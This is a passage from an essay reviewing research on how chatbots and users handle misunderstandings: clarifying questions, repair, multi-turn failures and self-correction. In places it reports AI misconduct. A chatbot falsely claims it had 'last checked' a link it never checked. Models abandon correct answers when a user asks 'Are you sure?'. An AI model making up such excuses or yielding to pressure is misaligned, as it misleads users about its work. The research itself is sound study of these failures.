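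Some of the omissions are hard to criticize. One user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting, and says it must hold the user's weight and the plates. The catalogue lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and doesn't list a limit for the other. Chen, Wu and Chang count the request as faulty because it doesn't specify the weight in pounds. A good shop assistant might ask for the weight, but might equally recommend the bench with the listed limit and mention that limit.

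### How often people ask

People also let many ambiguities pass. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied about 100 conversations from a building task in the computer game Minecraft. One person, the architect, could see a target structure and told another, the builder, which coloured blocks to place. Experts had already marked the phrases that could refer to more than one thing. The builders asked about task details but hardly ever about these phrases, and the researchers found only one that was even close to the subject of a later question.

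In one conversation, the architect wanted blocks on each side of "the previous one", which could have meant two things. The builder guessed wrong. The architect replied, "not the one you just placed", and the builder moved the blocks and asked, "like that?" A language model given the same conversation up to the ambiguous instruction asked which of the two the architect meant. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, asked a relevant question about five of the 16 phrases with an ambiguous position or object, and the human builders asked about none.

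The comparison favours the models, because they were instructed to include a question if anything was potentially unclear. They were also small or fairly old, and only one person judged whether their questions were relevant. The study suggests why people who understand English well may not ask. A misplaced block is easy to move, so the human builders could guess and then check with little effort. When an instruction left out the colour of the blocks, which couldn't be inferred, a builder asked what colour to use.

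*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), studies how chatbots and their users build common ground in real conversations. It reports that chatbots were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up question. The people in this comparison were the chatbots' users, who asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the chatbots. But users and assistants have different roles, and in another set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, that person asked for clarification in 2% of turns, the same rate as the chatbots.

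Follow-up questions are stronger evidence against the chatbots. Users asked about 16 times as many as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as a person playing the assistant. Users also corrected the chatbot or reworded their request in about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% when the assistant was a person. The two sets of conversations involved different tasks, so the chatbots don't account for all of that gap.

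In one of the collections, 12% of conversations began with a correction or rewording of this kind, but once a user had made one, the chance that the next turn would be another rose to 30%. Either the chatbots handled the first correction badly, or some requests were difficult from the start. Researchers cannot tell which from the logs alone.

Shaikh and colleagues also made a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from users, in which a model has to judge whether to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or simply answer. Seven models averaged 23%. They were almost perfect when they only had to answer, but took the right initiative just 2% of the time when they had to ask something. However, the researchers chose the messages with the help of a program that predicted how users would continue, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance. One message that supposedly calls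 for a clarifying question is "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people who ask that would rather have an answer. The low score is better evidence of a habit of answering than of poor comprehension. When the researchers added an instruction to ask whenever their program predicted trouble, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 54%.

### Guesses that later turns build on

Answering first is harmless when the user can correct the answer at once, but riskier when the user reveals what they want bit by bit and the model has already committed to an answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight and can make 20 an hour. The last piece adds that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that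 has already answered "three hours" then has to start again, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving only 12, and Jay needs five hours.

The 15 models did 39% worse on average in these conversations than when they received the whole instruction at once. Their performance dropped much less when all the pieces arrived in one message, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. The researchers found that models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier attempts. Nobody tells the model that it has misunderstood, so it has to work out from new information that its earlier answer no longer holds.

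Newer models still have this weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and measured a drop, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for GPT-4o. The improvement is small for about two years of progress. The researchers limited replies to 1,000 tokens, which may have left the newer models less room than usual to reconsider.

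To find out how much a model's earlier replies were misleading it, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced all of those replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results would have changed by chance anyway. A smaller comparison accounted for this, using conversations that had gone badly for one open model, and removing the model's earlier replies still helped a good deal.

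Removing earlier replies helped models choose the right software commands but made them worse at writing code, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. Whether earlier replies help or mislead a model therefore depends on the task.

Training can remove much of the difficulty. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's score on piecemeal instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7% after the researchers trained it to wait until it had enough information and then answer as it would have answered the complete instruction. Teaching the model to wait helped so much that the original failures probably did not come from an inability to combine information across turns.

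Repair is harder when the misreading happened several turns ago. Suppose a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant takes this to mean a flight that leaves before six. Several questions later, it suggests a flight and the user rejects it. The rejection shows that something went wrong but not where. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, designed a method for finding the mistake. It considers every flight the user might want and estimates a probability b(x) for each flight x, given the conversation and the rejection. The suspicion score for the assistant's interpretation of turn i is then

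c_i = sum of b(x) over all flights x that interpretation i rules out

For example, three flights might remain possible, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An interpretation's score is the total probability of the flights it rules out. "Before six" scores 0.9 if it rules out the first two, and "from the nearer airport" scores 0.1 if it rules out only the third. The method discards interpretations with very high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores, and keeps the rest.

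In free-form conversations on four subjects, this method reduced the number of extra turns needed to reach the right answer by 46% to 79%, compared with the best alternative. It works from a list of the assistant's interpretations, which ordinary chatbots don't keep in this form, and a separate program does the calculation, so the result is weak evidence of whether models can find their own misreadings. But it shows that a bare "no" from the user, together with the rest of the conversation, often contains enough information to find the mistake. A chatbot could therefore often find it without needing the user to explain exactly what went wrong.

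### What a fair test of repair would need

Most of these experiments test whether a model sticks to a fact or completes a task. To test repair in the conversation analysts' sense, an experimenter would give the model a message with two plausible readings and correct whichever one it chose. The experimenter would then ask a question whose answer isn't stated in the correction, such as whether the violinist's concert can go ahead.

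Some of the corrections should be misleading. This takes care, because users are the authority on what they meant, and a model that accepts "I meant the bottle" is doing the right thing. A misleading correction has to contradict something the user has already made clear, for example by claiming that the first message was about a piano. The model should then point out the conflict or ask about it. One way to score both kinds together is

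repair score = P(accepts | genuine correction) − P(accepts | misleading correction)

A model that accepts every correction scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does one that accepts none. A model that accepts 90% of genuine corrections and 20% of misleading ones scores 0.7. For factual questions, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) already uses a similar paired design. It gives the model an argument for a wrong answer if the model was right, and for the right answer if the model was wrong.

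Each correction should also be tested in several wordings with the same meaning, and each wording should be repeated many times. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) averages over eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately, because more aggressive users got more agreement. Small details can distort a comparison. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines an existing benchmark in which some challenges name an answer and others don't, and in which the user demands a concise reply, which may leave the model too little room to reconsider. Also running each conversation without the correction, as Huang and Zhang did, would show how often the model changes its reading anyway.

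People should take the same test as the models. They would read the transcript, including a first reply that somebody else wrote, and then respond to the correction. The readers in the block experiment did much the same and still made mistakes, so models shouldn't be expected to score perfectly. People and models should also get the same instructions, because if only the models are told to ask questions, we can't compare how readily each group asks.

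Finally, the models should be current and run with the reasoning settings that people use. Huang and Zhang tested recent models, but nine of the eleven ran without visible reasoning, and no people took part. The block experiment included people but used older models. Lachenmaier and colleagues included a misleading suggestion and varied the wording of their challenge, but never told a model what the user had meant.

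## Does the conversation succeed because the human does the understanding?

Pütz and Esposito call a chatbot's performance "parasitic" on the intelligence of its human partner, which could refer to several kinds of human contribution. Users steer a chatbot with feedback during the conversation, as when the user said that the bottle had broken. They also read sense into its replies, as Garfinkel's participants did with random answers. Before the conversation, people wrote the texts the model learned from and judged its replies during training.

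If a chatbot succeeds because a person steers it or reads its answers generously, it should fail when nobody is there to do either. Removing the person can't test the influence of training, because the effects of training remain in the model's weights.

### How users steer

People do a lot of repair work in chats. *The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations* examined 21 transcripts from a range of workplaces and found that errors, dissatisfactions, apologies, shortcomings, implicit signals and added context could each start a repair. The users and chatbots then classified the trouble, specified it and managed it. Some repairs proceeded in small steps, some established common ground and some validated a result. Besides correcting facts, users refined the style of a text or reframed the task.

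The study treats this repair work as an ordinary part of collaboration, not only as a response to failure. Someone who asks for a less formal email after seeing a draft may have only just realized what they want, so not every repair corrects a misunderstanding.

Users also adapt to the chatbot. Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025), in *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, had 32 Hungarian speakers chat with one in English on three consecutive days. As the participants got used to it, they changed how directly they wrote, how they handled topics and how they repaired problems in the conversation. In Okada's *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model* (2024), non-expert users reworded their requests and negotiated the meanings of words, often apparently expecting the system to share knowledge that it lacked. Pütz (2026), in *Making Sense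 through Disagreement*, found cases in a collection of two million chats where users questioned or disagreed with a reply. Pütz argues that users do this with methods they also use with people, but change them subtly when talking to a model.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user turns in 109 real conversations to find out how common feedback is. They counted praise, rewordings, complaints with or without a correction, and requests for missing information as feedback. Feedback made up more than half of user turns late in long conversations, and most of it was negative. A table in the paper implies a higher share, 109 of the 111 turns from the fifth onwards.

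The sample probably inflates both figures. About two-thirds of the conversations came from an earlier study that had selected turns containing feedback. Users who are satisfied early may also stop writing, so late turns come disproportionately from conversations that are going badly.

Liu and colleagues also used a program to score the quality of the chatbots' replies before and after a complaint. When the scoring took the complaint into account, the second reply scored higher than the first only 58% of the time. The researchers then gave a stronger model just the user's original message, and its reply scored higher than the original chatbot's 81% of the time. When the stronger model was also given the complaint, that rose to 89%, but in a direct comparison its replies with and without the complaint scored about equally well. The scores came from a program rather than from users, but they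 suggest that a better model can often do without the correction that a weaker one needed.

A user's understanding may not be enough for success, either. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, studied 24 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each one, a user noticed a factual error and pursued it over several turns. Erdal describes four ways in which users held the chatbot to account:

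- They stated what they knew to be true, which contradicted the chatbot's claim.
- They asked questions whose answers they already knew.
- They suggested an explanation for the error, such as that the chatbot had hallucinated or deceived them.
- They complained.

The thesis takes its title from a user who wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop. After the chatbot gave several wrong links, the user decided to find the page without its help. The user knew what they wanted and could tell that each link was wrong, but the conversation still failed because neither partner had the right address. Erdal selected conversations with persistent trouble, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

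### Making sense of a reply, or letting it pass

When the laptop user complained, the chatbot apologised and suggested that the link might have changed since it "last checked", although it had not checked anything. Erdal calls this "performative accountability": the user treats the chatbot as able to explain itself, and it produces something that sounds like an explanation. Erdal says such responses are inevitably misleading because the model has no memory of why it wrote the earlier reply. That goes a little too far, since a model can sometimes correctly identify a mistake by examining the transcript. But this excuse made sense only if the reader assumed that the chatbot had checked the link.

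People may also let a senseless reply pass. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) analysed 108 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that predates large language models. Some participants read Cleverbot's words on a screen, and others heard a person speak them. The researchers told some people in each group beforehand that a program would choose the words.

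Corti reports in *Developing the cyranoid method* that knowing about the program reduced the odds that participants would start a repair after any given Cleverbot turn by 41%, and that reading from a screen reduced them by 32%. If people who don't know about the program start a repair after 20% of turns, the odds are 1 to 4, and a 41% reduction in the odds lowers the rate to about 13%. The 41% seems to apply to people who heard a human speaker. For people reading a screen, which is closer to using a chatbot, the published coefficients imply a reduction of about 24%, though the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance.

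In one conversation, a participant asked about a strike on the London Underground. Cleverbot replied with a remark about a celestial being that could use divine intervention, and the participant wrote, "Fair enough." On average, Cleverbot dealt with 22% of the problems that people raised, while people dealt with 84% of those it raised. When Cleverbot failed to repair a problem, people went along with its reply more than half the time. Knowing about the program made no detectable difference to whether people answered its requests for clarification.

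In these results, people seem to put less effort into repairing misunderstandings when they know they are talking to a machine. That makes it less likely that people make up for the machine's failures in every conversation. People may treat today's chatbots differently from Cleverbot, which wrote far more nonsense. Either way, a test of comprehension needs a better measure of success than whether the user kept talking.

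### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. His owner and other questioners unknowingly made tiny movements when Hans reached the right number of taps, and the horse had learned to stop when he saw them.

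A chatbot can't see its user, but the user's words can work like those movements. "No, the bottle broke" contains the answer, and "Are you sure?" hints at a mistake if the user asks it only after wrong answers. Researchers can rule this out by using a questioner who doesn't know the answer, or by removing the questioner.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both with and without such a cue. In the version with the cue, they had the models review and revise their answers, but stopped the process as soon as an answer was correct, much as Hans's questioners did with their movements. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. This looks like successful self-correction, but each question had five possible answers and the model got up to two more attempts. A program that replaced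 each wrong answer with a random untried option would have reached about 88%:

75.8 + (2/4 × 24.2) ≈ 87.9

Without this cue, a model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions fell to 38.1% after one review. On a set of school maths problems, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1%, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Being told to look for problems may have misled the models by suggesting that there were some, but a model that could judge its own reasoning would have kept its right answers more often. Huang and colleagues showed that these models depended on outside help to correct their reasoning.

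### How training feedback can hide an ability

More recent experiments suggest that some models could recognise mistakes but didn't do so in their own replies. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. One error was that 1 + 1 = 3. When it appeared as the model's own answer, the model ended its turn without correcting it. When it appeared in the user's message, the model objected and gave the right answer. Tsui measured this difference as

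blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in model's reply) / P(right answer | error in user's message)

The experiment places the same mistake in either the user's turn or the model's. When the mistake is in the user's message, nothing there hints that anything is wrong, so the model has to find it without relying on the user's understanding. For 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

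Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples and judgments people provide in training. People tend to write polished answers, and to prefer them to answers that start badly and then recover. In several ordinary training sets, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets, its blind spot shrank by 76% on average. On school maths problems, the retrained model reached the right answer 55.6% of the time when the error was the user's and 36.3% when the error was its own. This is a blind spot of about 35%, down from 97%. The result shows that new training can largely remove the problem, and it supports the view that the earlier training caused it.

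Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. But every answer in these tests contained an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Planted errors may also exaggerate the practical effect. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

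Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without reasoning, recovered from planted errors in its own replies 84% of the time with reasoning and 12% without. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered steps in models' own chains of thought and found robust self-correction even in models without training in long reasoning (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*). They and Tsui agree that the ability is present before such training, though they differ on how readily models use it. The 2023 finding of Huang and colleagues therefore doesn't describe models well if they have learned to check their work as they go.

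A person can even make a chatbot's answers worse. When Saadat and Nemzer asked GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?", it changed far more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, lowering its score. Lachenmaier and colleagues also found that some of the models they tested were easy to mislead. These results show that a chatbot's answers can depend on its user's cues even when those cues aren't the reason it succeeds.

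People influence a model more broadly through training than through any one chat, and their influence isn't always helpful. Liu and colleagues trained a model on replies rewritten to address users' complaints, which improved its performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also found that some of the praise in chat logs came from users who had got the chatbot to produce harmful material, so training a model to earn praise could teach it to produce such material.

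Developers can also train a model without human judgments of its replies. For tasks with checkable answers, they can reward the model when its final answer is correct. Tsui suggests that this training makes models better at recovering from errors. People still choose the tasks and wrote much of the text the model first learned from. In this sense, Pütz and Esposito are right that human intelligence lies behind a chatbot's performance. But a student also learns from books and teachers, and the source of her knowledge doesn't tell us whether she can use it on her own.

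### Feedback that contains less of the answer

A model working without a person may still get feedback from its surroundings. If the chatbot in the laptop conversation had been able to open its links, a dead link would have led to an error page, showing that the address was wrong but not which page the user wanted. Similarly, running a program can show that it crashes, while a person might explain what it was supposed to do.

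A proof checker gives even stricter feedback. Lean accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules, whereas a human reader might fill gaps charitably. If a checker returned only "pass" or "fail", each attempt would provide at most one bit of information, so a thousand attempts would provide at most 1,000 bits, the equivalent of about 125 characters of ordinary computer text. That is far too little to supply the ideas for a long proof. Lean also returns error messages, which can show where a step fails and what remains to be proved, but the model still has to find a step that works. By contrast, the user in the violin exchange gave the answer in a single sentence.

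In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Roughly, the theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to the article, the startup's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

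People chose the problem and built the system, and a certificate for a finished proof doesn't record what help the system got. But the conjecture had been open for years, so a questioner had no known answer to give away by accident. Even if someone had made suggestions during the run, that would have been quite different from telling ChatGPT that the bottle broke. The proof also couldn't have succeeded just because a reader found sense in nonsense, since Lean would have rejected a gap however convincing the surrounding prose was.

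Human interpretation still matters in one step, checking that the formal statement in Lean expresses the intended conjecture, because Lean would also certify a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But this check is much easier than finding a proof, and it doesn't help the system find one.

### Conversations between models

Researchers can also remove the person by having two or more models talk to each other. Huang and colleagues tried this with three copies of GPT-3.5, which answered school maths problems, read one another's answers and revised their own. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. After two rounds of debate, which used nine answers in total, the copies were right 83.0% of the time, but taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. The improvement over a single answer therefore seems to have come from having several attempts, not from what the copies said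 to each other.

These were old models, and copies of the same model are likely to share weaknesses. Tsui suggests that several models working together might avoid the blind spot, because each would receive the others' mistakes as text it didn't write. But Abbaschian cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which communication breakdowns between AI agents were one of three main types of failure.

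Abbaschian illustrates the danger with an invented case. A head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should act or only prepare to act. The assistant chooses the more serious reading. The ministry's own assistant then takes the letter as an order, and the minister, who reads only a summary, assumes the matter is urgent. Each message seems to fit the one before, but nobody checks what the head of state wanted. Fluent exchanges between models are therefore no better evidence of comprehension than fluent exchanges with people, and both should be judged by whether the final result is right.

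Laban and colleagues' experiment with piecemeal instructions also had no live user, and the program that played the user never mentioned a misunderstanding. The models did poorly when the instructions came in pieces and much better when they received the whole instruction in one message, though they got no feedback in either case. Pütz and Esposito could cite the poor results as an example of what happens without human repair, but the models depended less on having a partner to correct them than on having all the information before they committed to an answer.

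Researchers could test communication between models more directly by giving one model a picture of the violin accident and having it describe the scene to another. The second model would ask questions and then predict whether the violinist could play that evening. Researchers could score the prediction against facts that only the first model had received, to see whether the information had got through without having to judge how sensible the conversation seemed.

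### Comprehension without a human partner

A system that proves an open conjecture has to take definitions from a text and use them correctly over many steps. If it had misread an important definition, the proof would very probably have failed or established a different result. A successful proof is therefore strong evidence of comprehension in the testable sense, at least for the mathematics involved. It also rebuts the suggestion that models succeed only when a person corrects or completes their work.

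It is much weaker evidence about the violin conversation. Mathematicians try to define everything that a proof depends on, while the user who wrote "it broke" didn't say what had broken. A model can follow definitions very well and still be bad at noticing when a casual remark has two readings. It may also need the user's help for reasons other than poor comprehension. Only Ana could tell Ben which glasses she meant, and if needing such a correction showed a lack of understanding, people would lack understanding too.

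The certified proof doesn't settle whether the system understands in the stronger senses. Searle could imagine his man in the room writing out the same proof by following rules, and Lean would accept it. The text would also be the same whether or not the system's words referred to quantum computers, and whether or not finding the proof felt like anything. Mathematicians could ask the system to explain the proof's main idea or adapt it to a related problem, and good answers would be further evidence that the system had grasped why the theorem is true. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience could accept all of those answers and still doubt that the system understood.

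## How should conversations between people and chatbots be designed?

Either the user or the model can do more to prevent and correct misreadings. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the way forward is to teach users "a new communicative competence", not to teach machines to understand. Users would learn to write in ways that suit the machine. They would also learn to monitor its replies closely and critically, because people are more likely to spot plausible nonsense if they already suspect it.

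### Teaching people to write better requests

Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, trained 107 people who had hardly used ChatGPT. After a video about what AI can and can't do, each person tried three times to get ChatGPT to act as a personal teacher and explain the dangers of social media. Each then learned one of three sets of guidelines and tried three more times, for 642 conversations in all. One set, which the researchers wrote for this kind of task, recommended describing each partner's role and the steps of the conversation. Another, from a published catalogue, included telling the chatbot to ask the questions. ChatGPT wrote the third.

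The requests and the resulting conversations were both better after the training. The change from before to after accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in people's own results for requests and 9% for conversations (partial eta squared of 0.083 and 0.090), which are moderate effects by the usual standards. The three sets of guidelines worked about equally well, though with groups of 20, 57 and 30 people, the study could have missed a modest difference. If tips written by ChatGPT are nearly as good as tips from specialists, this kind of teaching costs little to provide.

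But everyone received training and repeated the same task, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. GPT-4o did most of the scoring, and its labels matched those of human experts only 73% of the time on average. The guidelines taught people how to ask questions but not how to check the answers, and Koyuturk and colleagues acknowledge that they left out misinformation and overreliance. The study supports only part of what Pütz and Esposito propose, because it gives no evidence that people can learn to monitor a chatbot closely.

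### Why people give poor feedback

Users also have to tell a chatbot what is wrong with its replies. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about this and identified four barriers:

- Common ground: the chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user starts a new chat or gives up.
- Verifiability: replies take so much effort to check that users settle for what one of them called a "gut check".
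- Communication: the user can tell that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- Informativeness: the chatbot does too much or too little, and the user writes something like "try again".

Training could help with some of this. Inexperienced users often gave up because they didn't know they could give feedback. But the experienced users, who worked at technology companies and universities, had many of the same problems. They often repeated a request because that took less effort than explaining the fault, or finished the work themselves because that was faster. Those can be reasonable choices, and starting again may even be wise, since deleting a model's earlier replies often rescued a failed conversation in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

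Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that let users highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or open a separate panel where the model asked questions to turn a vague complaint into a specific one. Twenty people did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT. With FeedbackGPT, 58% of their feedback referred to the goal of the task, compared with 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% was specific enough to act on, compared with 66%. Their messages were also more than twice as long. More of their feedback was clearly worded (85%, compared with 78%), but that difference could be due to chance.

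The same people gave much better feedback without taking a course, so an apparent lack of competence is partly a lack of tools. Some of the gain was almost automatic, because a comment attached to a highlighted sentence is bound to be fairly specific. It's unclear whether the better feedback improved the writing. Participants rated the documents and their own productivity about the same with both systems, and nobody else graded the documents. Nine of the 20 felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

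### When a question is worth its cost

A model can take on some of that burden by asking clarifying questions, which models rarely do unprompted. Questions take up the user's time, however, so a chatbot shouldn't ask about everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 30% chance of having misread a request. Acting on the wrong reading would cost the user 10 units of time and annoyance, and answering a question would cost 2. If the user's answer settles the matter, the expected costs are

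answer at once: 0.3 × 10 = 3

ask first: 2

Asking saves 1 unit on average. With these costs, it pays whenever the chance of a misreading is above 2/10, or 20%.

If the user can easily correct a mistake, it may be better to answer at once than to ask. With a 30% chance of a misreading and a loss of only 4 if it happens, answering at once has an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 2 for asking, so the chatbot should answer. A clarifying question must also reduce the chance of a misreading enough to be useful. If the user's answer still leaves a 10% chance of a misreading with a loss of 10, asking has an expected loss of 2 + 1 = 3, which is no better than answering at once.

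A chatbot could instead state its interpretation, as in "I'm assuming the bottle broke", and then answer. Suppose reading this sentence is a loss of 0.5 to the user, and it reduces the loss from a misinterpretation from 10 to 4 because the user notices at once. With a 0.3 chance of misinterpretation, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.7, slightly better than asking. This only works if users read the sentence and object when it is wrong.

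Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of calculation into a working method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. A model lists several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much the answer would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement is enough to justify asking. Even a question that would greatly reduce the model's uncertainty isn't worth asking if every answer would lead to the same action. If a user wants to know how to pick up broken glass, for example, the advice is the same whichever hand dropped the violin.

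In a test of household planning, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. In another test, it often answered first when users could easily correct an answer. A program played the users in both tests, so the burden of questions and corrections on users was assumed rather than measured.

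When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of ordinary reasoning models, the models asked for clarification less often. Longer reasoning can help a model reinterpret what is already in the transcript, as it did for GPT-5 with garden-path sentences. But if the transcript doesn't show which glasses Ana wants, the model has to guess or ask.

### Training models to ask

To counter the habit of answering at once, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded each reply for what happened later in the conversation. During training, a second model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The reward was

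reward for a reply = average score of the whole conversation, over several simulated continuations

The score went up if the conversation was engaging and met the user's goal, and down if it was long. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. A complete program scores well at first, even if it makes unwanted assumptions about punctuation. A question about what the user wants scores worse until the simulation reaches later turns, where the user's answer leads to a program that works.

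Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% on three tasks over the same model instructed to ask questions. For example, the share of correct programs rose from 11% to 13%, and the share of correct maths answers rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4%, though some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

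The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, and on about 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. The gap between the two rates widened from roughly 7 points to 25, so the model had become better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones, as well as more likely to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method aimed at needless questions. It compares asking a particular question now with letting the model continue and ask any later questions on its own. The method repeats this comparison during training because the value of the extra question changes as the model improves.

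Simulated users are convenient but can be misleading. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model as assistants, using different user simulators, and had 283 people compare them on writing tasks. The assistant trained with a model told to play a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, which is no better than chance, and using a larger model to play the user didn't help. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. Models that play users tend to be more cooperative and tidy than real people, who leave things out and rephrase confusingly.

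This is a reason for caution about any method tested only on simulated users, though it isn't a direct replication of Wu and colleagues' study, because the reward and the model were different.

Training with a simulated user can work well enough if the reward is specific. For the image task in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the researchers hid some details from image descriptions and rewarded the assistant for the share it recovered by asking questions. If they hid four details and its final description included three, it scored 0.75. With 76 human partners, the trained assistant got closer to the target images and needed fewer questions and less time. This reward may have transferred better to real people because recovering a hidden detail is harder to fake than a generally pleasing conversation.

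### Asking about an ambiguous reference

Khebour and Krishnaswamy studied ambiguous references like the "it" in the violin message, but in conversations about shopping, in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (November 2026). A customer asks "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The model receives a list of the jackets the customer might mean, and can ask about features such as brand or position before naming one. It gains 1 point for the right jacket, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. Asking a question that settles the matter therefore raises the model's average score whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%. This threshold is much lower than in the earlier example because the penalty for asking is so small.

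Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, asked questions in 52% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 74% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to do something, such as put an item in the basket. It chose correctly slightly less often than a policy of never asking (78.2% against 79.2%). But its instructions described it only as a shopping assistant and didn't mention that it had to identify an object, so the results are better evidence of a poor habit than of a lack of ability.

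Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained the model to imitate a program that had the right answer and the number of questions needed to reach it. The trained model asked questions only in the ambiguous cases, and in all of them, and its average score rose from 0.486 to 0.938. They also left the trained model unchanged and added a small separate component, BACE, to decide whether to use the model's question or its answer. BACE learned this mainly from rewards and scored 0.940, practically the same. In the 48 hardest cases, BACE stopped at the right time with the right answer in about 27, compared with 23 for imitation alone.

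These results suggest that knowing how to word a question and when to ask it are separable skills, and that a model can learn the timing without changing how it writes. But the task made the timing easy. A clear case listed only one object, so "ask while more than one object is left" was a nearly perfect rule, and BACE followed it in over 99% of its decisions. In real use, a chatbot has no list of everything a user might mean, and customers don't answer every question exactly, unlike the simulated customer.

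### What clarifying questions do to the user

A good question can improve the answer that follows, but it may also change how carefully the user reads that answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026), another study from November 2026, tested this with 180 people. Half answered two clarifying questions before each reply from an assistant, and the other half received the reply straight away.

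Everyone worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a personal preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but people could choose whether to install it themselves. The assistant asked about preferences in two of the three parts, and its reply always matched the person's answers. One of the three replies met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. A faulty reply might match someone's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive. For people who had answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't.

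The questions made people feel better understood. They rated the assistant's understanding of their requirements and preferences at 5.4 out of 7, versus 4.9 in the other group, and their satisfaction at 5.3 versus 4.9. Both differences are about a third of a standard deviation. Trust ratings did not differ detectably.

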